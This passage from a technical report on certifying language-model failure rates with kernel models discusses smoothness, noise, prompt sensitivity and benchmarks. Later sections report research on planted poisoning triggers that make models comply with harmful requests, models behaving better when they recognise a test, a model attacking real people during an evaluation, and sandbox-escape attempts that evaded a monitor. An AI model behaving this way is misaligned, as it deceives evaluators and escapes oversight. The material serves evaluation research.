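Categorical settings, such as which search tool the assistant uses, have no natural distances. One option is to fit a separate model for each combination of categories, but this multiplies the number of tests by the number of combinations, which is 1,024 for ten on/off switches. Another is to multiply the kernel by a correlation ρ whenever two categories differ. This helps only if ρ is very close to 1. With B = 1, a correlation of 0.9 allows the failure rates of two tools to differ by up to 45 points at the same temperature and context length. Reducing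 that limit to 5 points requires a correlation of 0.99875.

An evaluator can include prompts by representing each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from the text. Embeddings often have hundreds of coordinates or more. With 768 coordinates and ν = 5/2, the exponent 2 + d/ν would be about 309.

The exponent is much lower if the prompts lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside that space, because the evaluator then only needs to rule out bumps along the surface. For a surface of dimension m, the exponent is 2 + m/ν, which is 4 when m = 5 and ν = 5/2. The certificate then covers only prompts on the surface, and an attacker may write a strange prompt that lies off it.

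Additive structure also lowers the exponent. If f is a sum of functions that each depend on one setting, the evaluator has to learn d curves instead of one function of d variables, so the exponent falls to 2 + 1/ν. For ten settings and ν = 5/2, halving ε multiplies the number of tests by about 5 instead of 64. If f also contains terms for pairs of settings, the exponent is 2 + 2/ν.

An additive model cannot represent a failure that needs two conditions at once. For any two temperatures s and t and context lengths u and v, it implies

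f(s, u) = f(s, v) + f(t, u) − f(t, v).

The flawed assistant from the earlier example, which fails half the time in one small region of the square, violates this equation. For a point inside that region and three suitable points outside it, the left-hand side is 50% and the right-hand side is zero. Testing such groups of four settings can reveal an interaction only if one of the four falls in the bad region. Adaptive plans also require care with additive kernels, because Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that the wide interval is necessary for one such kernel.

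Two prompts can have nearly the same embedding but different failure rates. For example, adding the word "not" may reverse the meaning of a request while moving its vector only slightly. Suppose the kernel value between two prompts is 0.999 and their failure rates are 2% and 70%. With B = 1, the rates could differ by at most 4.5 points, so a 68-point gap requires f to have a norm of at least 15. If the vectors are identical but the rates differ, no B is large enough, because the failure rate is no longer a function of x. The evaluator can then certify only the average failure rate over the prompts that share a vector, weighted by how often each occurs.

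### Noise

An interval that assumes R = 1/2 everywhere is too wide where failures are rare. The method of Teutsch and colleagues can narrow it, but only if the evaluator knows an upper bound on the variance in advance. Two 2025 papers instead model how the variance depends on the failure rate.

Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, model the log-odds g = log(f/(1 − f)) and put the norm bound on g. The model's estimate of g at each tested setting also gives an estimate of the variance there, which the confidence set uses. The set stays valid when the evaluator chooses tests adaptively or stops at any time. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a related inequality that also weights tests by their variance. Akhavan and colleagues say its dependence on the variance is sharper than that of their own inequality.

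In the log-odds model, smoothness applies to the log-odds of failure, so a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% counts as much toward the norm bound as a rise from 33% to 50%. The model also keeps estimated failure rates between 0 and 1.

The constants make the interval impractical for now. A failure rate of 1% corresponds to g = −4.6, so the norm bound b on g must be at least 4.6. The half-width of the interval for g contains the factor b(6 + 2b³), which is about 920 for b = 4.6. The model's standard deviation must fall to about 1/200 of its starting value before the interval is narrower than the range from −b to b that the evaluator assumed at the outset.

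Automated graders cause errors that more tests do not remove. Suppose a grader marks a share p of good answers as failures and misses a share q of real failures. The evaluator then measures

p + (1 − p − q) f(x)

instead of f(x). If the grader misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms, a certificate that the measured rate is below 1% shows only that the true rate is below 2%. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, even a perfect assistant has only a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. People can check a sample of the grader's verdicts to estimate p and q, but estimating q requires real failures, which are rare in a safe system. A grader that makes more mistakes on long inputs also changes the shape of the measured function.

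The intervals for fixed plans assume that noise is independent across runs. Teutsch and colleagues extend their intervals to correlated noise, if the evaluator can supply a matrix that bounds the correlations. Under the correction given earlier for families of similar prompts, 240 runs at one setting with a correlation of 0.01 provide only as much information as 71 independent runs. Reusing the same 240 tasks at each setting is worse, because an unusually easy set lowers the estimated failure rate across all settings. Drawing a new task from the pool for every run avoids both problems.

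### A random function or a bounded norm

An evaluator can avoid choosing B by assuming that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The upper limit is then the posterior mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiplier does not depend on B. For a fixed plan with 10,000 grid points, δ = 0.05 and λ = R = 1/2, the multiplier is 4.94, slightly smaller than the 5.94 needed under a norm bound of 1. The reduction is much larger for an adaptive plan, because the interval for a random f needs no √γₙ term.

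Assuming that the score is a random draw from a Gaussian process can also give better regret rates than a norm bound. Iwazaki proves that a standard search algorithm then has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if ν > 2 and 2ν + d ≤ ν². These conditions hold for d = 2 and ν = 3, where the best possible rate under a norm bound is T^0.625. The proof uses the fact that, with high probability, a random draw has a single highest peak that is clearly higher than the others and curved like a parabola at the top.

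Neither assumption implies the other. Random draws are too rough to have a finite norm, and they are extremely unlikely to be flat with one narrow spike, which is the shape of a hidden fault.

Under a norm bound, a 95% certificate has at most a 5% chance of being wrong for each system that satisfies the bound. Under the random-function assumption, the 5% limit applies only to the average error rate over hypothetical systems drawn from the prior, so a certificate could be wrong every time for one kind of fault and still meet the guarantee if the prior makes that fault rare enough.

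Taken literally, the prior in the running example also gives each setting a 50% chance of a negative failure rate and a 16% chance of one above 100%.

### When f is only close to the assumed class

A real failure rate will rarely satisfy the norm bound exactly. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study what happens when some function with norm at most B stays within a distance η of f everywhere. They show that this error can shift the posterior mean at x by as much as

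η √n σₙ(x)/λ.

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the results, Σ zᵢyᵢ, so if each reading is off by up to η, the mean is off by up to η Σ|zᵢ|. This is at most η√n √(Σ zᵢ²). Since √(Σ zᵢ²) is at most σₙ(x)/λ, the error in the mean is at most η√n σₙ(x)/λ.

For evenly spread tests, √n σₙ(x)/λ equals the square root of the effective dimension, so the shift grows as the evaluator runs more tests. The plan of 2.4 million tests with ν = 5/2, ℓ = 0.2 and λ = 1 has a half-width of 5 points and an effective dimension of about 500, so the bound multiplies η by about 22. A kink of 0.1 points, too small to notice in testing, raises the guaranteed half-width from 5 points to about 7.3. With λ fixed, running about 30 times as many tests lowers the half-width to roughly 5.2 points, and further tests widen it again.

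An optimiser can work without knowing η. Bogunovic and Krause give an algorithm that removes apparently poor settings in phases, using intervals that ignore the error. These intervals may be invalid, and the algorithm may eliminate the best setting, but a nearly optimal one survives. Its regret contains a term of order ηT√γ_T, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order ηT. This does not help a certifier, who needs valid intervals and therefore a numerical limit on η.

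Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, show that for some kernels the multiplier on η grows only as a power of log n when the test points are random. Their conditions hold for suitable kernels on a space with joined edges, but ordinary Matérn and squared-exponential kernels on a bounded region do not automatically satisfy them. The improvement also appears only at very large numbers of tests. For two settings and 2.4 million tests, their expression, with its constant set to one, is still about 3,200, compared with 22 in the example.

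Bogunovic and Krause point out that, for many kernels, some function in the space can approximate any continuous f as closely as desired if B is large enough. The evaluator can therefore use a smaller B by accepting a larger η, but has to justify both values.

### Checks on held-out settings

An evaluator can check the whole model at once by drawing new settings at random, running the system many times at each, and seeing whether the measured failure rates fall inside the model's intervals. The evaluator must fix ν, ℓ and B before the check. Anyone who changes the kernel after a failed check needs new held-out settings, because the old ones have influenced the model.

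If the check finds no errors, it supports the claim that the intervals are correct at most settings. If the intervals were wrong at more than 5% of the configuration space, 59 random settings would all miss the errors with probability below 5%. This calculation assumes we know the failure rate at each held-out setting. With few runs per setting, the check detects only large errors.

A check on held-out settings does not support a claim about every setting, because a few dozen random settings can easily miss a small bad region. The held-out settings also come from the configuration space the evaluator defined, so they give no information about prompts or tools outside it.

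Passing does not confirm B either, because an interval based on too small a norm bound can still contain f almost everywhere. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a norm bound four times too small, 8,662 of 10,000 runs never tested an unsafe input.

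## Where the failure rates of language models are not smooth

Every kernel certificate assumes that f has a norm of at most B, which implies that the failure rate never changes abruptly. But a language model's failure rate can change abruptly in response to a missing colon, a planted phrase or a sign that the run is a test. How much this undermines a certificate depends on the shape of the change and on which claim the evaluator wants to make.

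### Steps, ramps and spikes

A step is a jump in the failure rate across a boundary, for example from 0 to 50% at a particular context length. All functions in a Matérn space are continuous, so for every ν a step has infinite norm and exceeds every finite bound B.

A steep ramp has a finite norm, but a large one. Suppose f rises from 0 to 50% over a width w and is flat on either side. As with the hidden bumps, the squared norm comes mainly from the derivatives of order ν + d/2, which have a size of about w^(−(ν+d/2)). They differ from zero in a layer of thickness w along the whole boundary, so the squared norm is about w^(−(2ν+d)) · w, and the norm is of order

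w^(−(ν+(d−1)/2)).

For the document assistant, four settings in a row give a lower limit on this norm. Space them a distance w apart along the context axis, two on each side of the ramp. Their failure rates are 0, 0, 50% and 50%, so

f(x₁) − 3f(x₂) + 3f(x₃) − f(x₄) = 1.

For a function with norm at most B, this sum is at most B√(20 − 30k(w) + 12k(2w) − 2k(3w)), where k(w) is the kernel value at distance w. With ℓ = 0.2, B must therefore be at least the values below.

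| Width of the ramp, as a share of the context window | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 20 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 620 | 45,000 |

The minimum number of tests grows as B^(d/ν), where B is the norm bound and d is the number of settings. For ν = 5/2 and two settings, raising B from 1 to 150 multiplies the minimum by about 55. As the ramp's width w shrinks, the minimum grows as w^(−(d + d(d−1)/(2ν))), so for ν = 5/2, halving the width multiplies the minimum by 5.3 with two settings and by about 270 million with ten. The growth is this fast because a norm bound that allows a ramp along a whole boundary also allows a single bump, narrower than the ramp, anywhere in the configuration space, and the evaluator has to rule out all those bumps.

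The squared-exponential kernel is stricter still. Its functions are so smooth that if one is constant over even a small region, it must be constant everywhere. A ramp that is flat on either side therefore has infinite norm, however gentle its slope.

A step in the failure rate is easy to find when the failing region is large, because many tests land there. The evaluator can then fit a separate model on each side of the step, or exclude a strip around it from the configuration space and stop the system from running in that strip.

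A spike is worse, because tests usually miss a spike narrower than the gaps between them. A million tests spread evenly over 16 settings are about 0.4 apart on the unit cube, and a grid with just three values of each setting would take 43 million. If the system fails only when each of the 16 settings lies in a particular tenth of its range, a million random tests have about a one in ten billion chance of finding the fault. A certificate with B = 1 may still exclude such a spike, but only because of the assumption about B.

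### Changes of wording and format

Early research on how much the form of a prompt matters used older and smaller models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, on 53 tasks. With LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between the best and worst format reached 76 percentage points of accuracy. On one task, deleting the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. GPT-3.5 was steadier, with a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats, but its largest gap was 56 points.

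Sclar and colleagues also tested for smoothness directly by changing one element of a format, then another, and checking whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in 32.4% of the sequences on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on other tasks, whereas three unrelated numbers would be in order 33.3% of the time. Even a random walk, which is about as jagged as a function with ν = 1/2, would take two steps in the same direction half of the time. But sampling error weakens this result. Each accuracy came from 250 examples, which gives a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points, so where the true accuracy hardly changed, chance would also put the three measured values in order about a third of the time.

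Prompt formats that lead to very different accuracy may also be easier to tell apart in the model's internal representations. A simple classifier given the representation of a prompt could identify which of ten formats it used with at least 98% accuracy. When the classifier was given only two coordinates of the representation, its accuracy correlated moderately with the gap in task accuracy between formats (0.42 with one worked example in the prompt, 0.56 with five). A kernel that measures distance in such a representation might therefore work better than one that counts edits to the text.

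#### How much comes from grading

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers mark answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions. The usual automatic marking of multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, so it can miss a correct answer in another form. Under this marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model read the answers and judged their meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

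Average accuracy was then almost flat, but answers to individual questions still switched between correct and wrong. People marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. This share was 88% on short factual questions and 52% on graduate-level science questions. An evaluator can mostly ignore these switches when certifying average accuracy, but not when making a claim about every prompt.

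*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical questions. Under one kind of rewording, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but their accuracy fell by only 6 and 8 points, respectively. Some answers changed from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another, and these changes do not lower accuracy.

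Models used as graders are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two graders a pair of equivalent instructions and asked them to choose the better of two responses, 20 times per question. The majority choice was the same under both instructions for 8 of 10 questions with GPT-4o-mini and 7 of 10 with GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, but the result is a reason to settle the grader's instructions before testing starts.

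#### Newer models

Better grading has not eliminated the effect. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed questions from eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Across the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points. The GPT-5 runs used minimal reasoning, so they may understate what the model can do with more reasoning. Claude's small drop from paraphrasing agrees with the findings of Hua and colleagues, but its larger drop from typos suggests that surface noise is a separate problem.

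Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the marks, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The second part measures how often the same question is marked differently under different wordings. Suppose a model always answers 60% of the questions correctly, always fails 20%, and answers the other 20% correctly under half the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24% of the total. For real models, this share reached about half. That is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from the model's randomness.

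These benchmarks measure accuracy rather than safety, and with safety prompts, some small edits should also change the system's behaviour. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on safety questions and then changed the context. On questions about conflicts over resources, the models chose the safe answer 93.8% of the time on average, the best result of three categories, but this category also had the worst average brittleness score after the change, 37.5%. An evaluator who treats the two versions as neighbours because their texts are similar would expect the good result to carry over.

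Where wording affects the failure rate unpredictably, the evaluator can drop the kernel and test a finite list of formats. With 320 permitted formats and a 1% limit on the failure rate, the evaluator runs the system 299 times in each format and issues the certificate only if all 95,680 runs pass. By the zero-failure rule, the certificate covers each listed format's failure rate, averaged over the task pool. The system has to convert input in any other format to a listed one or refuse it.

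### Standing instructions and planted triggers

Changing a model's standing instructions can change its failure rate sharply. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often six models used software tools safely under instructions that encouraged tool use, were neutral, or stressed safety. The share of safe runs ranged from 74% to 95% for the Claude model and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. Because the instructions differed in meaning, this effect is distinct from sensitivity to wording. Still, a test under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to safety under another. With B = 1, GPT-5.2's difference of 57 points is possible only if the kernel correlation between the two sets of instructions is at most 0.84.

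The same applies to other categorical settings, such as the language of a conversation or whether a request arrives in one turn or several.

Some steps in a model's failure rate are created deliberately. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to find out how many documents this takes. They used a harmless behaviour, in which the models produced gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

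In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues planted triggers through fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, but it mostly still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. The failure rate therefore spikes at the trigger and is low at neighbouring phrases.

A kernel makes this kind of fault harder to see. Suppose the kernel value between the trigger and a similar phrase is 0.99, and long testing has shown a failure rate of zero for the similar phrase. Assuming B = 1 then limits the failure rate at the trigger to √(1 − 0.99²), or about 14%, but the true rate may be close to 100%. Random testing would not help either. If the trigger were a specific sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random three-token string would match it once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

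The claim about the average may still be true of such a system, since ordinary users almost never type the trigger, but it is false for a deployment that includes the attacker, who can use it every time.

No one knows how common such triggers are in released models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in the main phase of training survive the safety training that follows, and the earlier results they cite are inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Testing more prompts is not a practical way to find triggers, but an evaluator who can inspect the training data or the model's internals has other ways to look for them.

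### Systems that recognise a test

All the methods so far assume that a run in a test has the same failure probability as a run at the same setting in deployment. This is false if the system can tell a test from deployment and behaves differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, found strong signs of this ability in late 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

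A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic looked for a link between the two by examining its models' internal states during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the figures from Anthropic's report. The internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

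A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could complete with an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative. The result comes from one environment, and from an explicit announcement rather than the model's own suspicion that it was being tested.

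A model's belief that nothing around it is real can make it behave worse, and the model can hold that belief when it is wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repetitions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

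#### Why more tests do not help

Suppose the system fails at a rate g₁ when it takes a run for a test and g₀ when it does not. If it takes a share a of test runs for tests, and a share b of deployment runs, then

measured rate − deployment rate = (a − b)(g₁ − g₀).

The number of tests does not appear in this formula. The gap disappears only if the system behaves the same way whether or not it is suspicious, or is equally suspicious in tests and in deployment.

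For example, let a = 0.96 and b = 0, and suppose that the system never fails when it suspects a test and fails 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured failure rate is 0.04 × 10% = 0.4%, while its failure rate in deployment is 10%. It has a 30% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, which would certify an average failure rate below 1%. This reading of the 96% figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every suspicion changes the outcome.

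In a kernel model, the difference between test and deployment acts as one more setting, with two values. All the evaluator's data come from the test value, and the claim is about the deployment value. Let ρ be the kernel correlation between the two. Even if the evaluator knew the failure rate exactly at every test setting, the error in deployment could still be as large as B√(1 − ρ²). Keeping this error to 1 percentage point with B = 1 would require ρ to be at least 0.99995, and test results contain no information about ρ.

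Only evidence of how the model behaves when it does not detect a test can help. The evaluator can make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for instance by building them from deployment records, or can count failures after release, though that count includes only the failures someone notices. AISI also let models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the tested version had its safeguards turned off. If monitors miss failures at a similar rate in deployment, the observed failure rate there will be too low as well.

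### Quantities that do vary smoothly

Average failure rates often change gradually with temperature. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran models many times on the same safety prompts. Gemma 3N E4B, a small open-weight model, failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. On a second set of 90 prompts, three of four models had roughly constant failure rates between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3%. Roig's measured repetition rates for Llama 3.1 8B also fall steadily over four temperatures.

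Testing at three or four temperatures cannot rule out a spike between them, but the measured changes are far smaller than the running example's kernel allows. The choice of prompts affected the failure rate more than temperature did. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N's failure rate was 5.5% on the first set of prompts and 19.5% on the second.

The shape of the curve also depends on what counts as a failure. At temperature 0, GPT-OSS 20B had a failure rate of 7.8%. Incoherent text accounted for 6.1 percentage points of that, and only 1.3% of responses were harmful, so the model's falling curve may mostly describe incoherence. If an evaluator combines several kinds of failure in f, the curve may be smooth but hide a change in one of them.

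For a fixed prompt and answers of limited length, the failure rate varies smoothly with the temperature T when T is above zero. A model gives each possible next token a score z and samples it with probability proportional to exp(z/T). These probabilities can be differentiated with respect to T any number of times, and so can the failure rate.

A differentiable f can still be steep. Suppose one token leads to a failure and another to a pass, and the safe token's score is only 0.01 higher. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the safe token, but it fails 27% of the time at temperature 0.01 and 48% at 0.1. Nearly all of the rise happens in the first tenth of the temperature range.

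Top-p sampling, a common option in deployed systems, can create a true step in the failure rate. It limits the model to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability p. With p = 0.9, a token with probability 0.91 is the only candidate. If a slightly higher temperature lowers its probability to 0.899, the next token joins the list, and its chance jumps from zero to about 10%. If that token leads to a failure, the failure rate jumps too.

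The number of attempts is another quantity with a smooth curve. If a prompt has a failure probability of p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Averaged over many prompts, this curve still rises without steps, and each attempt adds no more than the one before. But its height can be hard to predict. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, the probability of at least one failure is 1% after one attempt, 9.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If 1% of prompts always fail and the others never do, that probability stays at 1% however often the user repeats the prompt.

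### What averaging smooths and what it certifies

The average failure rate over many tasks is smoother than the failure rates on individual tasks. Suppose each task has its own switching point, a context length at which the assistant goes from always passing to always failing. Each task's failure rate is then a step, and the average at context length u is the share of tasks whose switching point lies below u. If the switching points are spread out, the average rises gradually over the range they cover.

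Averaging does not help if every task switches at the same point, for example because the software cuts off all text beyond a fixed length. It also leaves small steps if the pool of tasks is finite. With 10,000 tasks, the average typically deviates from a smooth curve by up to 0.9 percentage points. In the running example, the bound for functions slightly outside the kernel's space multiplied such an error by about 22, which would turn this deviation into 19 points. The evaluator can avoid the steps caused by a finite pool by drawing a new task for every run from an unlimited source, such as a program that generates tasks, and certifying the average over that source.

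#### Paraphrases

The same method works for wording. For each test, the evaluator picks a setting, draws a random paraphrase of the task and runs the system once. The result is still a pass or a failure, so the noise satisfies R = 1/2, and averaging over paraphrases needs no extra tests. The effect of wording, which would otherwise be a series of jumps in f, becomes part of the noise.

Averaging also limits f independently of B. Since failure rates lie between 0 and 1, the averages for two prompts differ by at most the share of their paraphrases that does not overlap. If a paraphrasing program's output distributions for the two prompts overlap by 90%, the averages differ by at most 10 percentage points.

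The certified claim is then about the average failure rate over paraphrases. If that average is below 1%, fewer than 2% of the wordings can have a failure rate above 50%, but a few could still fail every time. If just under 1% of wordings always cause a failure, a user who tries 100 random wordings has about a 63% chance of hitting at least one. Someone who knows which wordings those are can cause a failure on the first try.

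The claim becomes stronger if the deployed system replaces each prompt with a random paraphrase before answering. The average over paraphrases is then the actual failure rate for that prompt, and an attacker can no longer choose the exact text that the model reads. This protects against a trigger only if the paraphrase usually removes it.

#### Neighbouring settings

For continuous settings, the evaluator can average the failure rate over settings drawn from a Gaussian distribution around each point x, with standard deviation s in every direction. With the right s, this gives a norm bound that holds for any failure rate, including one with steps and spikes.

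Averaging multiplies a wave of frequency ξ in f by exp(−s²ξ²/2), which almost removes the short waves. The squared-exponential norm divides the square of each wave's strength by a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ²ξ²/2). If s = ℓ/√2, the two exponential factors cancel exactly, and the squared norm of the averaged function is

∫ f(x)² dx / (2πℓ²)^(d/2).

A failure rate is never above 1, so on the unit square the integral is at most 1. With ℓ = 0.2 and d = 2, the norm is therefore at most 2.0. (Draws that land outside the square count as passes here, which makes the claim weak near the edges.)

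So B = 2 is a proven bound in this case, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how smooth f is. With a fixed list, λ = 1 and the tighter multiplier, about 170,000 tests are enough for a half-width of 0.05 at 10,000 grid points. The corresponding figure for the original function, under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and B = 1, is 1.15 million. In ten dimensions, the proven bound rises to 32.

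The cloud has a standard deviation of 0.14, or 14% of the range of each setting, so the certificate limits only the average failure rate in a wide neighbourhood of each point, which is a weaker claim. The flawed assistant from earlier fails half the time in a region a tenth of the range wide in each direction, yet its worst neighbourhood average is only about 3.8%, so it meets a 5% limit on those averages.

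A smaller cloud brings the claim closer to a claim about every setting, but raises the norm bound. With ℓ = 0.02, the cloud has a standard deviation of 0.014 and the norm bound B is 20. The shorter length-scale also gives the tests about a hundred times as many components to resolve. As the cloud shrinks to a point, the required number of tests grows without limit, because the claim approaches one about an arbitrary function at every setting.

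## Evaluation methods that apply kernel models to language models

Evaluators of language models can usually do tens to thousands of runs, far fewer than a certificate covering every setting requires. Several methods from 2026 give useful estimates with that many runs, but they support weaker claims or use extra information, such as other models' results or the tested model's token probabilities. Smoothness over inputs accounts for only part of the reduction in runs, and an auditor needs to know which part.

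### A prior learned from other models

ProEval, developed by Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, estimates a model's average failure rate on a benchmark and searches for questions that the model fails. Each setting x is now a question, and a Gaussian process models the failure rate f(x). If N other models have already answered the same questions, the evaluator can compute the kernel from their results. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if model i failed question j and 0 if it passed, and let ûⱼ be the share of models that failed question j. The prior mean at question j is ûⱼ, and the kernel is the sample covariance

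k(j, l) = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ûⱼ)(yᵢₗ − ûₗ) / (N − 1).

Two questions have a high kernel value if the same models tend to fail both, even if their texts have nothing in common.

Suppose two of four earlier models failed both question A and question B, and the other two passed both. The prior mean is 0.5 for each question, and every kernel value is 1/3. With a noise variance of 1/12, a new model's failure on A raises its predicted failure rate on B from 50% to 90%, and a pass lowers it to 10%.

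Now suppose all four models passed question C. The kernel value between C and every question, including C itself, is zero, so the prediction for C stays at 0% with no uncertainty, even if the evaluator tests C and the new model fails. The estimate misses any failure on questions that every earlier model passed.

An evaluation with this kernel needs few tests because the kernel has at most N − 1 independent directions, where N is the number of earlier models, no matter how many questions the benchmark contains. With 15 earlier models, the effective dimension is at most 14.

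The evaluator uses a fixed design, repeatedly testing the question that most reduces the posterior variance of the average, until the budget runs out. The final estimate is the average of the posterior means over all questions, which is a form of Bayesian quadrature.

ProEval has two kernels for questions that no model has answered before, and these do rely on smoothness over text. Both apply a Matérn kernel to question embeddings. One uses the output of a standard embedding model unchanged. The other first passes that output through a small neural network, which Huang and colleagues train on earlier results.

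### Where the savings come from

Huang and colleagues report that on four benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to come within 1 percentage point of the true average. When the kernel was built from other models' scores, one or two tests were often enough to reach that accuracy.

One or two pass/fail results contain very little information about an average, so the estimate must already have been close before the first test, because similar models had similar failure rates. The evaluator also cannot tell when the estimate has come within 1 point of the true average, because the true average is unknown.

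A comparison on nine datasets shows how much each kernel contributes. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school mathematics problems, StrategyQA has yes/no reasoning questions, MMLU has law questions, and GQA has questions about images. In the other four, the model rates content for safety, and it counts as a failure when the model disagrees with human raters. The table gives the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after the model was tested on about 1% of each dataset.

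| Dataset | Tests | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Raw embeddings, new benchmark and model | Trained embeddings | Other models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 15 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| DIVE | 15 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 20 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 15 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
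| MMLU | 15 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA | 16 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP | 7 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat | 15 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The kernel built from other models' scores beat random sampling on all nine datasets. The Matérn kernel on raw embeddings beat random sampling on two datasets in the default setting, and on six in the setting that treats both the benchmark and the model as new. The Matérn kernel's better results in the second setting are probably luck, since that setting uses less information: the prior mean is a constant 50% instead of an average over other models.

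Luck affects this comparison because each kernel result comes from a single run, while the figure for random sampling is an average over five. If errors follow a normal distribution, one run of an equally accurate method would beat the random-sampling average about 57% of the time, or on about five of nine datasets. Six wins are therefore no evidence of an advantage, whereas nine would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

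Huang and colleagues also ran the kernels on randomly chosen questions and averaged five runs, which makes the comparison fairer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the kernel based on raw embeddings then beat random sampling on one of the nine datasets, and the kernel based on other models' scores again beat it on all nine.

Raw embeddings did better on most other models. For GPT-4o, they beat random sampling on eight of nine datasets in the default setting. Across all 15 other models, they beat it in 92 of 131 comparisons (70%), while the kernel built from other models' scores beat it in 107 (82%). But the prior mean for raw embeddings also came from other models' results, so their modest advantage over random sampling may have little to do with smoothness.

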